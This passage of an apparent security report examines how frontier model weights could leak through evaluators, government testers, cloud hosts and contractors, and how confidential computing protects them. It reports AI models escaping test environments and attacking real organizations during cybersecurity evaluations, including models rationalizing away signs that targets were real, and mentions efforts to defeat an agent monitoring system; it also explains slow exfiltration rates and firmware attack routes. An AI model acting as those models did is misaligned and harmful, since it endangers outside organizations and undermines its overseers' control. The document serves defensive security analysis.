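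Disclosure laws also skew the public record toward thefts of personal data. Uber filed notices with state attorneys general because the stolen files contained personal data, so the public has a count of the drivers affected. Those laws do not cover model weights. A Fireworks customer that lost an unfinished model may have had no duty to tell anyone except its investors or clients, and no public count of the "incomplete models" exists.

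Selling access to a stolen model would be hard to hide, because customers might recognize its style or get it to identify itself, as users recognized Mistral's model. A company that released a stolen model as its own would face similar suspicion. The record is therefore more reassuring about commercial piracy of closed models than about espionage.

A partner with no known incidents may have had some that went unnoticed, though none of this shows that states have stolen frontier weights through partners. The cases here also don't provide a breach rate, because nobody has counted the partners that had similar access and lost nothing.

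## Outside and government evaluators: access terms and incidents

Outside evaluators test AI models for dangerous abilities and for bad tendencies, such as deceiving users. Developers use them partly because developers might miss problems themselves, and partly because the public has reason to doubt a company's tests of its own product. Evaluators often get access to unreleased models with reduced safeguards, but published accounts rarely describe an evaluator holding a copy of the weights.

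### What evaluators receive

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort model access into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can send inputs and read the outputs, sometimes including the reasoning the model writes out before answering (its chain of thought). Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets the evaluator see all the internals and retrain the model. Developers often allowed only black-box access, shared little technical information, and gave evaluators days instead of weeks.

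A developer can give evaluators white-box access without giving them a copy of the weights, by letting them run some of the deeper analyses through an interface to its own servers. The table therefore splits white-box access in two. Its last column is inferred from what each kind of access allows.

| Access | What the evaluator can do | What a thief gains by taking it over |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs | Use of the model until the developer ends it, and answers for training an imitation |
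| Grey-box | Also see word probabilities or selected internal signals | The same, plus clues to the model's size and architecture |
| White-box through an interface | Also study or retrain the model on the developer's servers | The same, plus any internal data the interface lets out |
| White-box with a copy | Study or retrain the model on the evaluator's own machines | The weights |

Anthropic's rules for outside cybersecurity tests fit the first row. Since August 2026, Anthropic has asked evaluators to block every outside connection from the test environment by default, except the one to the model's API. A model running inside the test environment would not need this exception, so the weights are evidently somewhere else.

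METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI models can work on their own, has some of the broadest access. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given it access to models and free use of them. METR (2026) considers these sensitive: credentials for unreleased models or models without their usual safeguards, those models' outputs, and confidential facts about architectures, training, release dates and developers' internal incidents.

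Some of METR's work depends more on documents than on models. Anthropic gave it unpublished material for a review of the company's February 2026 risk report, and METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also let METR test internal models and read non-public evidence about how they control their AI agents. The companies could decide which of that evidence METR published. METR has also tried to defeat Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents. The results could show what the monitoring misses, so someone planning to steal weights might value them more than access to the model.

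METR limits this risk by showing an unreleased model's outputs only to the researchers evaluating it, who refer to the model by a random animal codename even among themselves, according to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026).

Apollo Research specializes in detecting whether models secretly pursue goals their developers did not intend. Charnock and colleagues found that Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes that explanation from the model's system card, the technical document a developer publishes with a new model. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate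 for most such evaluations. A short test limits how long a stolen credential would be useful, but a developer could get most of that benefit by replacing credentials during a longer test.

Irregular, a security company with offices in Israel and the United States, builds simulated computer networks and measures how well models can attack them. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI had cited its evaluations in the system cards for GPT-4, o3, o4-mini and GPT-5, and that Anthropic and the UK government used its scoring framework. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, which leaves little time to check each environment by hand.

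### Government testing before release

AISI tested 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. In 2025 the US government refocused CAISI on national security. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving both bodies versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded, and details of how the safeguards worked. Both therefore have query access and a good deal of information access.

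A US executive order of June 2, 2026 added a framework under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* notes that the order also directs agencies to set up a classified process for measuring those models' abilities, and that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare nevertheless called the result a "de facto" licensing system. If developers can't realistically refuse, they have less power to negotiate where the government runs their models.

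For weight security, where the model runs matters more than the 30 days. Officials who send questions to a developer's servers have only query access, however early they start. Installing the model on an agency's own machines creates another copy of the weights, possibly before the developer has placed any with its public cloud hosts. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework, so outsiders have little basis for judging which arrangement agencies use.

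Officials can't send classified test questions to an ordinary commercial data center, so agencies have a reason to want the model on a system approved for classified work. They could install it in a government facility or use one of the isolated cloud regions that companies such as Microsoft and Amazon run for this purpose. The cloud option may not add another organization that holds the weights, since both companies already host frontier models, but it would still add a site and a group of administrators.

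### A model on a government supercomputer

OpenAI announced in January 2025 that it would work with Microsoft to deploy one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Researchers at Los Alamos and two other US nuclear weapons laboratories were to share it. The plan therefore required OpenAI to allow a copy of the model's weights on government hardware.

The laboratories wanted to use the model for research, not evaluate it, but installing a model at a testing agency would have similar consequences for security. It isn't clear from the announcement alone who can open the files or whether OpenAI encrypted them. A weapons laboratory has guards, cleared staff and long experience of protecting secrets, so a criminal group would probably find it much harder to steal from than a commercial data center. But it is also an obvious target for foreign intelligence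 services. If the machine is on a closed network, OpenAI can't monitor it remotely for misuse and would depend on the laboratory to report a theft.

### Attacks on METR

METR has publicly described two security incidents it had in the first half of 2026. In March, a software fault exposed a researcher's personal server to the internet. The server contained a key to METR's account for publicly available models. An attacker took the key and used about $600,000 worth of computing over three weeks.

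METR's normal work helped to hide the theft. Its evaluations use models so heavily that staff were used to large volumes and strange error messages. The developer had also given METR free computing, so there was no bill to attract attention, and at the time METR had no way to put a spending limit on the key.

In May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it. They seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. METR took nearly all its public services offline. Around the same time, a flaw in one of these services had left unpublished evaluation data exposed, including some outputs from sensitive models that should not have been stored there. METR restored the service a few days later without noticing the flaw, and learned of it only when an independent researcher reported it. METR's investigation found no sign that the attackers had discovered the flaw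 or read any non-public data.

Neither incident involved weights. The March attacker gained unauthorized access to models that anyone could buy access to, and the researcher who owned the server had no access to sensitive models. But the May attack is direct evidence that criminals consider evaluators worth targeting. METR had already passed a SOC 2 Type I audit, which examines whether an organization's controls are suitably designed as of a particular date but doesn't test whether everyone follows them afterwards. METR has since hired a security lead, tightened its rules on personal servers and begun monitoring for unusual use of its keys.

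### Irregular's test network

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had carried out the intrusion at Hugging Face after breaking out of a test environment that OpenAI ran itself. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its past test runs for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations from a test environment supplied by Irregular.

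The models were told to attack a fictional target and were wrongly told that they had no internet access. Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which had known the connection was open. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the affected organizations, and neither had noticed the attacks.

The same vendor's tests also led to incidents involving two other developers' models. According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular reported on July 29 that an OpenAI model had attacked a real website that shared its name with a fictional target. Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had exploited a weakness at an undisclosed company after an evaluator's error gave the model internet access. Irregular told ComplexDiscovery's sources that the Meta incident came from the problem Anthropic had already described.

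In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular attributes the matching name to a human oversight and presents all the public disclosures as one issue from a single test scenario. It says the issue occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. Irregular had no evidence that anyone had breached its customers' systems or leaked their data. The customers here are the developers, not the organizations the models attacked.

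Anthropic reported that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario, which is hard to reconcile with there having been only one. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that Irregular did not give a total number of incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that a shared cause did not make the incidents a single incident. He also complained that outsiders could not check Irregular's account, which gave no dates and did not name anyone responsible for the fixes.

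Anthropic also revised its account. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In July it had described the incidents as mainly operational failures, but by September it had concluded that the models had also behaved badly, by explaining away signs that their targets were real and pursuing the task recklessly.

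No one has reported a loss of weights. Anthropic said that these tests ran on dedicated machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems, and that no model tried to copy itself out in the three incidents it reported in July. The open connection led out of the simulated network, which almost certainly did not contain the weights.

Still, at least one of Irregular's tests had an unintended route to the internet in January, and neither company noticed until July. An evaluator with its own copy of a model would rely on the same kind of network control to stop a thief from sending out the weights. The incidents are weak evidence of how Irregular would protect a weights file, since it might well guard one much more carefully than a simulated company. They are better evidence that a developer can't assume a partner's network is closed just because both companies believe it is.

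Sharing a vendor also had an advantage. Anthropic notified Irregular on July 27, and Irregular notified OpenAI two days later. If each developer had used a different vendor with the same fault, OpenAI might have taken longer to find out. This advantage depends on the vendor telling its other customers promptly, which developers could require in their contracts.

### The UK institute's tests

AISI's incident had a different cause. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access to measure what they could do under conditions like those of a human attacker, who can go online to download tools. The developers' filters against cyberattacks were also off.

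Between July 25 and 28, 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, some of them aimed at real people and organizations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only the vigilance of people outside the institute had prevented it.

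AISI stressed that no model had escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment that separates a test from the institute's other systems. It blamed persistent models, a very hard task that was sometimes set up incorrectly, open internet access and inadequate monitoring. OpenAI added that the instructions named the networks the models could attack but did not specify which uses of the internet were allowed.

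On July 28, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems, three days after the behavior began, and contained the problem within about an hour. That was much faster than at Irregular, where the first incidents took months to discover, but the alert came from general security monitoring instead of a system that watched the tests. Three days would be ample time to copy out a frontier model, although AISI's monitoring might have detected a transfer that large sooner, and nothing suggests that AISI held any model weights.

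Anthropic has supported AISI's findings by describing the same events in its posts, and OpenAI has published details of its model's two actions. AISI named the models, counted the actions and planned an independent review by METR. Outsiders can therefore judge AISI's security better than Irregular's, although AISI may look worse than Irregular because it disclosed more.

### Why misuse of an evaluator's access is hard to spot

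Misuse of an evaluator's access is hard to detect because evaluators routinely send huge numbers of requests, ask for dangerous material and try to get around safeguards. METR mistook a thief's heavy use for the side effects of ordinary work. Irregular had a similar problem, because hacking tests normally fill the logs with hacking activity, and existing monitoring tools flag most of what the models are supposed to do.

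A thief with an evaluator's credentials could therefore do things that would quickly get an ordinary customer banned, such as collecting answers on a large scale for distillation or using a model that lacks safeguards to look for flaws in the developer's own systems. The contractor's role in the Mythos Preview case shows that someone can misuse a tester's permissions without the developer noticing.

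Unlike the evaluator, the developer can see every request if the model runs on the developer's servers, as it usually does. The developer can also ask the evaluator in advance how many requests to expect. A limit based on that estimate would have stopped the use of METR's stolen key much earlier.

### How deep access should go

The security case for restricting evaluators rests on RAND's point that every additional copy of the weights needs its own protection. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) apply similar reasoning to evaluators in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They drew on 39 experts, with support from Google. They list model theft as one of seven categories of risk, and also worry that an adversary could learn enough about a developer's training methods to build a similar model. In their view, these concerns have made developers cautious about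 what they share, and the lack of agreed security standards has added to that caution.

Hurel and colleagues don't want developers to shut evaluators out, and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Their clearest example of complete weights escaping through outside researchers is Meta's first Llama model, whose recipients had their own copies. That case supports a rule against handing out copies, but has little bearing on evaluators who work through an interface.

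Charnock and colleagues argue for giving evaluators deeper access to models, because an evaluator with only black-box access may miss a dangerous ability if the model refuses to show it or nobody thinks to ask the right question. An evaluator who can inspect the model's internals or retrain it has more ways to find such abilities. Stephen Casper, one of the paper's authors, had argued in an earlier paper that black-box access was insufficient for rigorous audits. Charnock and colleagues accept that deeper access makes theft and reverse engineering easier, but think developers can probably manage this with restricted interfaces, contracts, temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms.

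The risk of theft is a reason to give evaluators deep access. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a thief with the weights can do anything to the model. An evaluator who can't retrain the model can't estimate how dangerous it would be after a thief removed its safety training. Without that estimate, a developer may spend too little on protecting the weights.

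Much of this disagreement goes away if evaluators can retrain and inspect a model on the developer's servers. They would get most of the scientific benefit, and a thief who compromised the evaluators would find no copy of the weights to steal. But the developer has to build and supervise the interface, and can see what the evaluator is testing. The evaluator has to trust that the model behind the interface is the one the developer plans to release. Charnock and colleagues also warn that the more ambitious privacy tools aren't yet efficient enough for reliable use at large scale.

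A model's internet access during tests is separate from its evaluator's access to the model, although the 2026 incidents have led people to conflate them. The model can be online or offline whether the evaluator sees only its answers or studies its internals. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy said in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) that preventing internet access was a matter of "basic control measures". Irregular argues that some tests are unrealistic without controlled internet access, but it cut the connection entirely while it worked on a safer process. AISI now requires a specific justification for each use of internet access. These changes protect outsiders from the models under test but do much less to prevent theft of the weights.

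METR's investigation of the Irregular incidents is an example of deep access without access to the weights. Anthropic agreed to give METR transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents, the ability to query the relevant models, and interviews with employees who were free to share confidential information. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks. Most of the remaining risk to the weights comes from what METR's staff now know about Anthropic's systems.

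Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, want the law to make independent checks routine. They support the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress that would license outside organizations to verify developers' safety measures. They argue that the public learned of the summer's incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. A market for verification would give more organizations, some of them new and small, access to sensitive information. Developers now set their own conditions for each evaluator, but a license could require every evaluator to meet a security standard before a developer gives it access.

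## Evidence from other industries on cloud intrusions and supplier breaches

Banks, governments and software companies rented computers and outsourced technical support long before frontier developers did. Official investigators have examined some of the resulting breaches closely, and their findings give a fuller account than the AI cases of how attackers get in through hosts and suppliers.

### The stolen Microsoft key

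In May and June 2023, a Chinese hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read the email of victims including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is an unusually detailed public account of a break-in at a major cloud host. The board, a US government body with members from the private sector, gathered evidence from 20 organizations, including Microsoft, which cooperated fully.

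The hacking group Storm-0558 got into email accounts without passwords by forging tokens. A token is a digital pass that Microsoft issues after a user logs in, and the email service accepts it in place of the password. Microsoft signs each token with a secret key to show that it is genuine, and Storm-0558 had obtained one of these keys. The key dated from 2016 and should have worked only for consumer accounts, such as Hotmail. But a flaw in how Exchange Online checked tokens let the key work for company and government accounts too, so the group could open essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

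Microsoft counted 22 affected organizations and 503 related personal accounts, and believed the group limited its targets partly to avoid detection. Even so, the group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did. It had paid for a premium license that included logs of access to its mailboxes, and its analysts had written an alert for unusual activity. Few, if any, of the other victims had the license. Microsoft told the Commerce Department about its breach a week later, but the department couldn't fully investigate because Microsoft hadn't kept detailed logs for customers without the license. A developer that rents machines could have the same problem if its host doesn't log who opened a weights file or doesn't share the logs.

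Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft of the key, but by March 2024 it still didn't know how or when the group had obtained it. Its leading theory was that the key had left a secure system by mistake and ended up in a debugging environment, where the group reached it through an engineer's account. In September 2023 Microsoft had said outright that a crash dump (a copy of a program's memory saved when it fails) had contained the key. It soon realized that it had no evidence of such a dump, but took six months to correct the statement. The theory is unproven, but weights could plausibly leak the same way, since crash reports from AI chips can contain parts of a model.

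The group had compromised that engineer's account in 2021. The engineer came from Affirmed Networks, which Microsoft had bought in 2020. Microsoft believes the group had broken into the engineer's computer before the purchase. After the purchase, Microsoft gave the engineer access to its corporate network. No direct evidence connects this intrusion to the stolen key, but it shows that an attacker can get into a large host through a small company that the host acquires.

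The board concluded that the 2023 intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. Microsoft had stopped replacing its consumer signing keys in 2021, after the manual process was linked to a major outage, and had no alert for keys that were too old. The board also noted a separate intrusion by a second state within about a year of the first. In that intrusion, disclosed in January 2024, a group linked to Russian intelligence reached Microsoft's corporate email, source code and internal systems.

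Microsoft cancelled the stolen key in June 2023, and Storm-0558 almost immediately tried to trick its victims into giving it access again, which suggests the fix worked. In November Microsoft announced its Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide program to improve security. It also changed its security leadership and stopped charging extra for some detailed logs. A Microsoft executive later took responsibility for the hack before Congress, as the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica noted. In *Cyber Safety Review Board*, Joyce (2024), a member of the board, credited the company with significant effort to improve its basic security. The board had wanted Microsoft to publish a plan with deadlines, since outsiders can't easily tell from effort alone whether the next stolen key would be less powerful.

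The Trump administration has since disbanded the board, according to ProPublica. If someone stole model weights from a cloud host now, the public might never get a comparable account of what went wrong.

### Engineers in China who maintained US defense systems

In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems for nearly a decade. The department required people who handled its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents. Microsoft therefore hired "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances, as intermediaries between its foreign engineers and the department's systems.

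An engineer in China would take on a support request, meet an escort in an online call, and send commands, which the escort copied into the government's cloud. That cloud held the most sensitive information below the "classified" level, including material that directly supported military operations.

One contractor, Insight Global, had a team of about 50 escorts who supervised Microsoft's China-based engineers and handled hundreds of interactions with them a month. The engineers were not counted in the 50, and ProPublica identified at least one other firm that supplied escorts. A host's support work can therefore involve far more people, employers and countries than a customer would guess from the contract, although no public figure covers Microsoft's whole support workforce.

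Many escorts could not judge what they were pasting. Insight Global advertised the job with pay starting at $18 an hour. It required a security clearance but listed specific technical skills only as preferred. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who had worked on the arrangement, said escorts would "have no idea" if a script with an innocent name did something malicious. He also thought such a script could disrupt only a limited range of systems.

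Microsoft replied that its foreign engineers had no direct access to customers' data or systems. It also cited an internal review of requests, automated code checks and other monitoring, any of which might catch what an escort missed. ProPublica found no known attack through the arrangement. But the lack of direct access does not rule out theft, because a malicious script could copy files without its author logging in.

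The Defense Department apparently knew very little about Microsoft's use of foreign engineers. ProPublica found that the security plan Microsoft gave the department in 2025 described escorted access but did not mention foreign engineers or the company's operations in China. A developer that asks a host only whether it supervises maintenance staff could likewise get an accurate answer that omits who those staff are and where they work.

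Microsoft and the Pentagon both made changes after the first article:

- Within days, Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for the Defense Department's cloud, in a statement quoted by Windows Central. It told ProPublica that it had used a similar arrangement for a separate government cloud, whose customers included parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments, and suggested that it would make the same change there.
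- In August the Pentagon sent Microsoft a letter of concern, ordered an outside audit and began investigating whether the engineers had harmed national security, according to ProPublica.
- In September it banned personnel from adversarial countries and required escorts to understand the technology they supervise. Cloud companies must also log each command, along with the identities and countries of origin of the people involved, ProPublica reported.
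- In December a new law required the Pentagon to bar people in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from direct or indirect access to its cloud systems. ProPublica noted that it also requires regular briefings to Congress on how well the controls work.

The September rules still allow escorted engineers from other countries. The Pentagon has not disclosed whether its investigation found anything, so it is not publicly known whether anyone abused the access.

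The arrangement existed because one customer had unusually strict rules and enough buying power to insist on them. A developer that rents ordinary commercial machines may have no such rules, in which case the host's foreign engineers wouldn't need an escort.

### Okta's support contractor

Okta sells software that companies use to manage their employees' logins. In 2022 it used contract support staff from Sykes, an outsourcing firm that another, Sitel, had acquired. An attacker who compromised a Sitel computer could therefore go through Sitel and then Okta to reach Okta's customers, many of whom had probably never heard of Sitel.

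On January 20, 2022, Okta noticed someone trying to add a password to a Sitel support engineer's Okta account. It suspended the account within about 70 minutes and alerted Sitel, which hired investigators. According to the timeline Okta (2022) published in March, Okta received only a summary of their findings eight weeks later. On March 22 the extortion group Lapsus$, a name that Mercor's attackers also used four years later, posted screenshots taken from the engineer's computer. Okta received the full report later that day.

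Okta at first feared that the breach had affected up to 366 customers, about 2.5% of the total, because Sitel support engineers had opened that many customers' accounts during the five days the attacker was in Sitel's systems. After investigating further, Okta (2022) concluded that the attacker had controlled one workstation for 25 minutes and opened two customers' accounts.

The attacker failed to reset any passwords or change any settings. Okta didn't allow support engineers to create users, download customer databases or open its source code. This is good evidence that narrow permissions can contain a breach at a contractor. However, the attacker had access for only 25 minutes, and might have found a way around the limits with more time.

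Okta ended its relationship with Sitel and took over management of the devices that outside staff use to reach its support tools. Okta had been slow to learn what happened in the breach, largely because Sitel owned the compromised computer and commissioned the investigation. An AI developer could face a longer delay, because a subcontractor might report to the company hosting its model weights, which would then decide what to tell the developer.

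### How many breaches involve third parties

Verizon, the US telecommunications company, publishes an annual study of data breaches. Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Breaches Surge 60% To Hit Half Of All Incidents* (2026) reports that the latest edition found third-party involvement in 48% of confirmed breaches, up from 30% a year earlier. The edition before that put the share at 15%. *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the latest dataset covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, but Verizon (2026) drew it from 2025, before this year's incidents at AI companies.

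Verizon defines third-party involvement broadly, to include vendors whose software gave the attacker a way in, vendors that stored the victim's data, and vendors connected to the victim's systems. The storage category includes cases where the attacker logged in to a vendor's service with the customer's stolen password, even if the vendor did nothing wrong. Verizon's lead researcher told Security Management (*Verizon 2025 DBIR*, 2025) that the previous year's figure also included software vulnerabilities. A company that failed to update a firewall it had bought could therefore count as the victim of a third-party breach.

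IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025) studied 600 organizations that had suffered breaches and attributed 15% of the breaches to a compromise of a vendor or supply chain, compared with Verizon's 30% for a roughly similar period. IBM assigns each breach one initial cause, so its figure excludes cases where a vendor became important only later, and may count a stolen password used at a vendor as a password problem. These definitions could explain much of the gap, though the two samples also differ.

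Neither percentage measures the chance that a given partner will be breached, because both leave out partners that were not involved in a breach. They also leave out thefts that nobody noticed. Verizon counts a breach only if someone has confirmed that an unauthorized party obtained data, according to Security Management (2024), so it would not count an undetected copy of a weights file. An investor that leaked a developer's expansion plans would also fit poorly into categories designed for vendors.

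These figures show that third parties are often involved in ordinary breaches, but we can't conclude from them that 48%, or even 15%, of attempts to steal weights would go through a partner.

### Stealing terabytes instead of emails

Model weights are much larger than the files stolen in most of these cases. If the State Department's 60,000 emails averaged 100 kilobytes each, they totaled six gigabytes, which would take 48 seconds to copy at one gigabit per second. A terabyte would take more than two hours. An unusual transfer of weights should also be easier to recognize, because few people have a good reason to copy a complete set, whereas employees read email all day from many places.

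However, a patient thief can copy the file slowly. Storm-0558 had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. In that time, a thief could remove a terabyte at an average of 2.2 megabits per second, less than a typical high-definition video stream. Five terabytes would need 11 megabits per second, which could still be hard to notice at a data center that serves millions of users. The size of the weights therefore protects them only if someone limits or monitors the total data leaving over weeks, as well as the speed at any moment.

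Developers also routinely move weights between data centers. A thief who compromised an approved destination, such as a less secure host, might not need to make a suspicious transfer.

The value of the weights changes who is likely to attack. Lapsus$ wanted publicity and money, and it gained little from its 25 minutes at Sitel. Storm-0558, which researchers have tracked for more than 20 years, is a better guide to the attackers a frontier developer should expect. Google linked at least one entity tied to the group to the attackers behind a 2009 campaign against Google and other companies. Those attackers looked for login source code, the engineers who wrote it, and the places where companies stored their keys. A group like this can spend years preparing to break into a host's login systems and save what it finds for a valuable target.

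A weights thief would need to succeed only once per model and could leave as soon as the copy was complete. A spy who reads email has to keep returning for new messages and risks being noticed each time.

The board found that the key Storm-0558 stole could have given access to some Microsoft and third-party applications besides email. It did not establish that the key would have worked on storage holding a customer's model, so the case does not prove that Storm-0558 could have taken OpenAI's weights from Azure.

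### Whether large clouds are safer than the alternatives

A large cloud company can spread the cost of security specialists, custom defenses and round-the-clock monitoring over millions of customers. Most developers would struggle to pay for the same protection, or to hire enough people with experience of fighting state hackers. The 2023 intrusion therefore doesn't show on its own that developers would be safer running their own machines.

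The board's comparison of cloud companies partly supports this argument. After the 2009 attacks, Google redesigned its login systems to check credentials, where possible, against a record of those it had issued, so that a forged one would fail. Amazon's system signs each request so that it authorizes only one specific action, and Oracle requires separate keys for each customer. Every main technical defense that the board recommended was already in use at one or more major cloud companies. A small developer that built its own login system would probably not match these defenses.

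Smaller companies were also the entry points in two of the cases above, Affirmed Networks and Sitel. Once Microsoft understood the problem with its key, it could revoke the key for every customer at once. If thousands of companies had been running their own email servers with the same flaw, many would have taken months to fix it.

A drawback of large clouds is that one failure can expose an enormous number of customers. The key stolen from Microsoft worked almost everywhere, which made it worth a state's effort to steal, whereas a key stolen from a developer's own login system would normally endanger only that developer. Large clouds also have more employees, contractors and acquired companies that an attacker could get in through, and customers can inspect very little of this.

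Large clouds probably protect machines better than most developers could on their own, at least against criminals and careless mistakes. The case is weaker for attacks by states, which have the most to gain from breaching a host with many valuable customers. It also depends on the host, since Microsoft lacked defenses that its main competitors had. Newer hosts such as CoreWeave and SpaceX have a much shorter record of protecting outside customers, so a developer can't assume they are as secure as Google or Amazon.

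Renting also leaves the developer's own weaknesses in place, because its employees still have passwords and still decide who can open the weights. A developer that moves from its own building to one excellent cloud may well reduce its total risk, but it gives up some of that benefit if it spreads copies across several hosts, as Anthropic probably has.

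## Laboratory attacks on AI servers and protected computing

A developer that rents an AI server controls only the software and weights it loads, while the host and the hardware makers supply the layers underneath. Researchers have repeatedly broken these lower layers in the laboratory, including some that chip makers designed to stop a host from reading its customers' data.

### The layers below the developer's software

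The table lists the main parts of a server that a host or supplier can reach. The last column assumes that the server has no confidential computing.

| Part | What it does | Who controls it | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Starts the chips and circuit boards before the operating system loads | Hardware makers write it, the host installs it | Control that can survive a reinstalled operating system |
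| Management controller | Lets technicians repair the server remotely | Host | Control of the whole server |
| Hypervisor | Divides one machine among several customers | Usually the host | The memory of every customer on the machine |
| Driver | Passes data and instructions to the AI chips | The chip maker writes it, the host or developer installs it | Weights on their way to the chips |
| Container tools | Give packaged programs access to the AI chips | Same as the driver | A way out of one customer's program and into the host's machine |
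| Memory | Holds the weights while the model runs | Host, physically | The weights |
| Interconnect | Carries data between processors | Host, physically | Weights and intermediate results in transit |

A developer that rents bare machines can install its own drivers and container tools and do without a hypervisor. The host still controls the firmware, the management controller and the hardware, which gives it enough access to read the weights. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, point out that an ordinary server keeps the weights unencrypted in its memory and sends them unencrypted between its chips. Anyone with enough control of the machine can read them.

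The management controller is a small second computer on the motherboard, with its own memory and network connection. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that a technician who logs in to it can see the server's screen, update its firmware and cut its power. They call the possible effects of unauthorized access "catastrophic". A host with thousands of servers can hardly do without these controllers, because it would otherwise have to send someone to each machine.

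### Flaws in container tools and management controllers

Wiz, a cloud security company, found several flaws in the Nvidia Container Toolkit, which gives containers (packaged programs that run separately on a shared machine) access to Nvidia's AI chips. In September 2024 it disclosed one that let a malicious container take control of the machine it ran on. Nvidia's fix at the time was incomplete, so Nvidia issued another in February 2025. In July 2025 Wiz disclosed a separate flaw with a similar effect and estimated that 37% of cloud environments had the vulnerable software. Nvidia fixed it in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit.

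An attacker needed only to run a container on a machine shared with other customers to use these flaws. A successful attack could have exposed the data and models of everyone on that machine. Frontier models are less exposed than smaller models on shared hosts, because each copy fills whole servers and rarely runs beside another customer's program. The flaws also matter to developers that run code they did not write, such as code from an AI model under test.

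The flaw in management controllers was in MegaRAC, firmware from AMI that many server makers use. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed that an attacker who could reach a controller over the network could bypass its login. The attacker could then control the server, install malicious firmware or damage the hardware. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.

AMI released a fix that month, but each server maker then had to adapt it and each host had to install it. A developer that rents the machines may have no way to check whether its host has done so. In June 2025 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers have exploited. It was the first management-controller flaw on the list. CISA did not name any victims, and no public evidence connects the attacks to model weights. Hosts usually keep these controllers on a separate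 network, so an outsider would often have to break into that network first.

### How confidential computing protects weights

Confidential computing treats everything the host controls as potentially hostile. Nvidia's version works only with a main processor that has a matching system, either Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. The processor protects a virtual machine, which is a section of the server that behaves like a separate computer, and Nvidia's AI chip extends that protection to itself. A developer could use it to run a model on a rented server as follows:

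1. The developer encrypts the weights before sending them to the host, and keeps the decryption key on a server of its own.
2. The main processor starts a protected virtual machine and encrypts its memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives. The AI chip starts in confidential mode and runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed.
3. The virtual machine and the AI chip agree on temporary keys and use them to encrypt the data that passes between them.
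4. Both chips produce attestation reports. Nvidia's chip signs its report with a key that traces back to a secret built in at the factory. The software that checks the report compares it with Nvidia's published list of approved firmware and asks Nvidia whether it has revoked any of the certificates.
5. If the reports match what the developer expects, its server sends the decryption key to the protected virtual machine.
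6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and sends them over the encrypted link to the AI chip, which stores them in a protected part of its memory and runs the model.
7. When the work ends, the chip wipes that memory and destroys the temporary keys.

The arrangement depends on step 5, because until then the host has only an encrypted file that is useless without the key. The developer's server can't inspect the machine requesting the key, so it has to rely on the reports.

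Confidential computing also moves some of the developer's trust from the host to the chip makers. Nvidia signs the firmware, certifies the chips and runs the services that check them. A thief who could sign firmware as Nvidia would not need to break the encryption.

### What the host can still see

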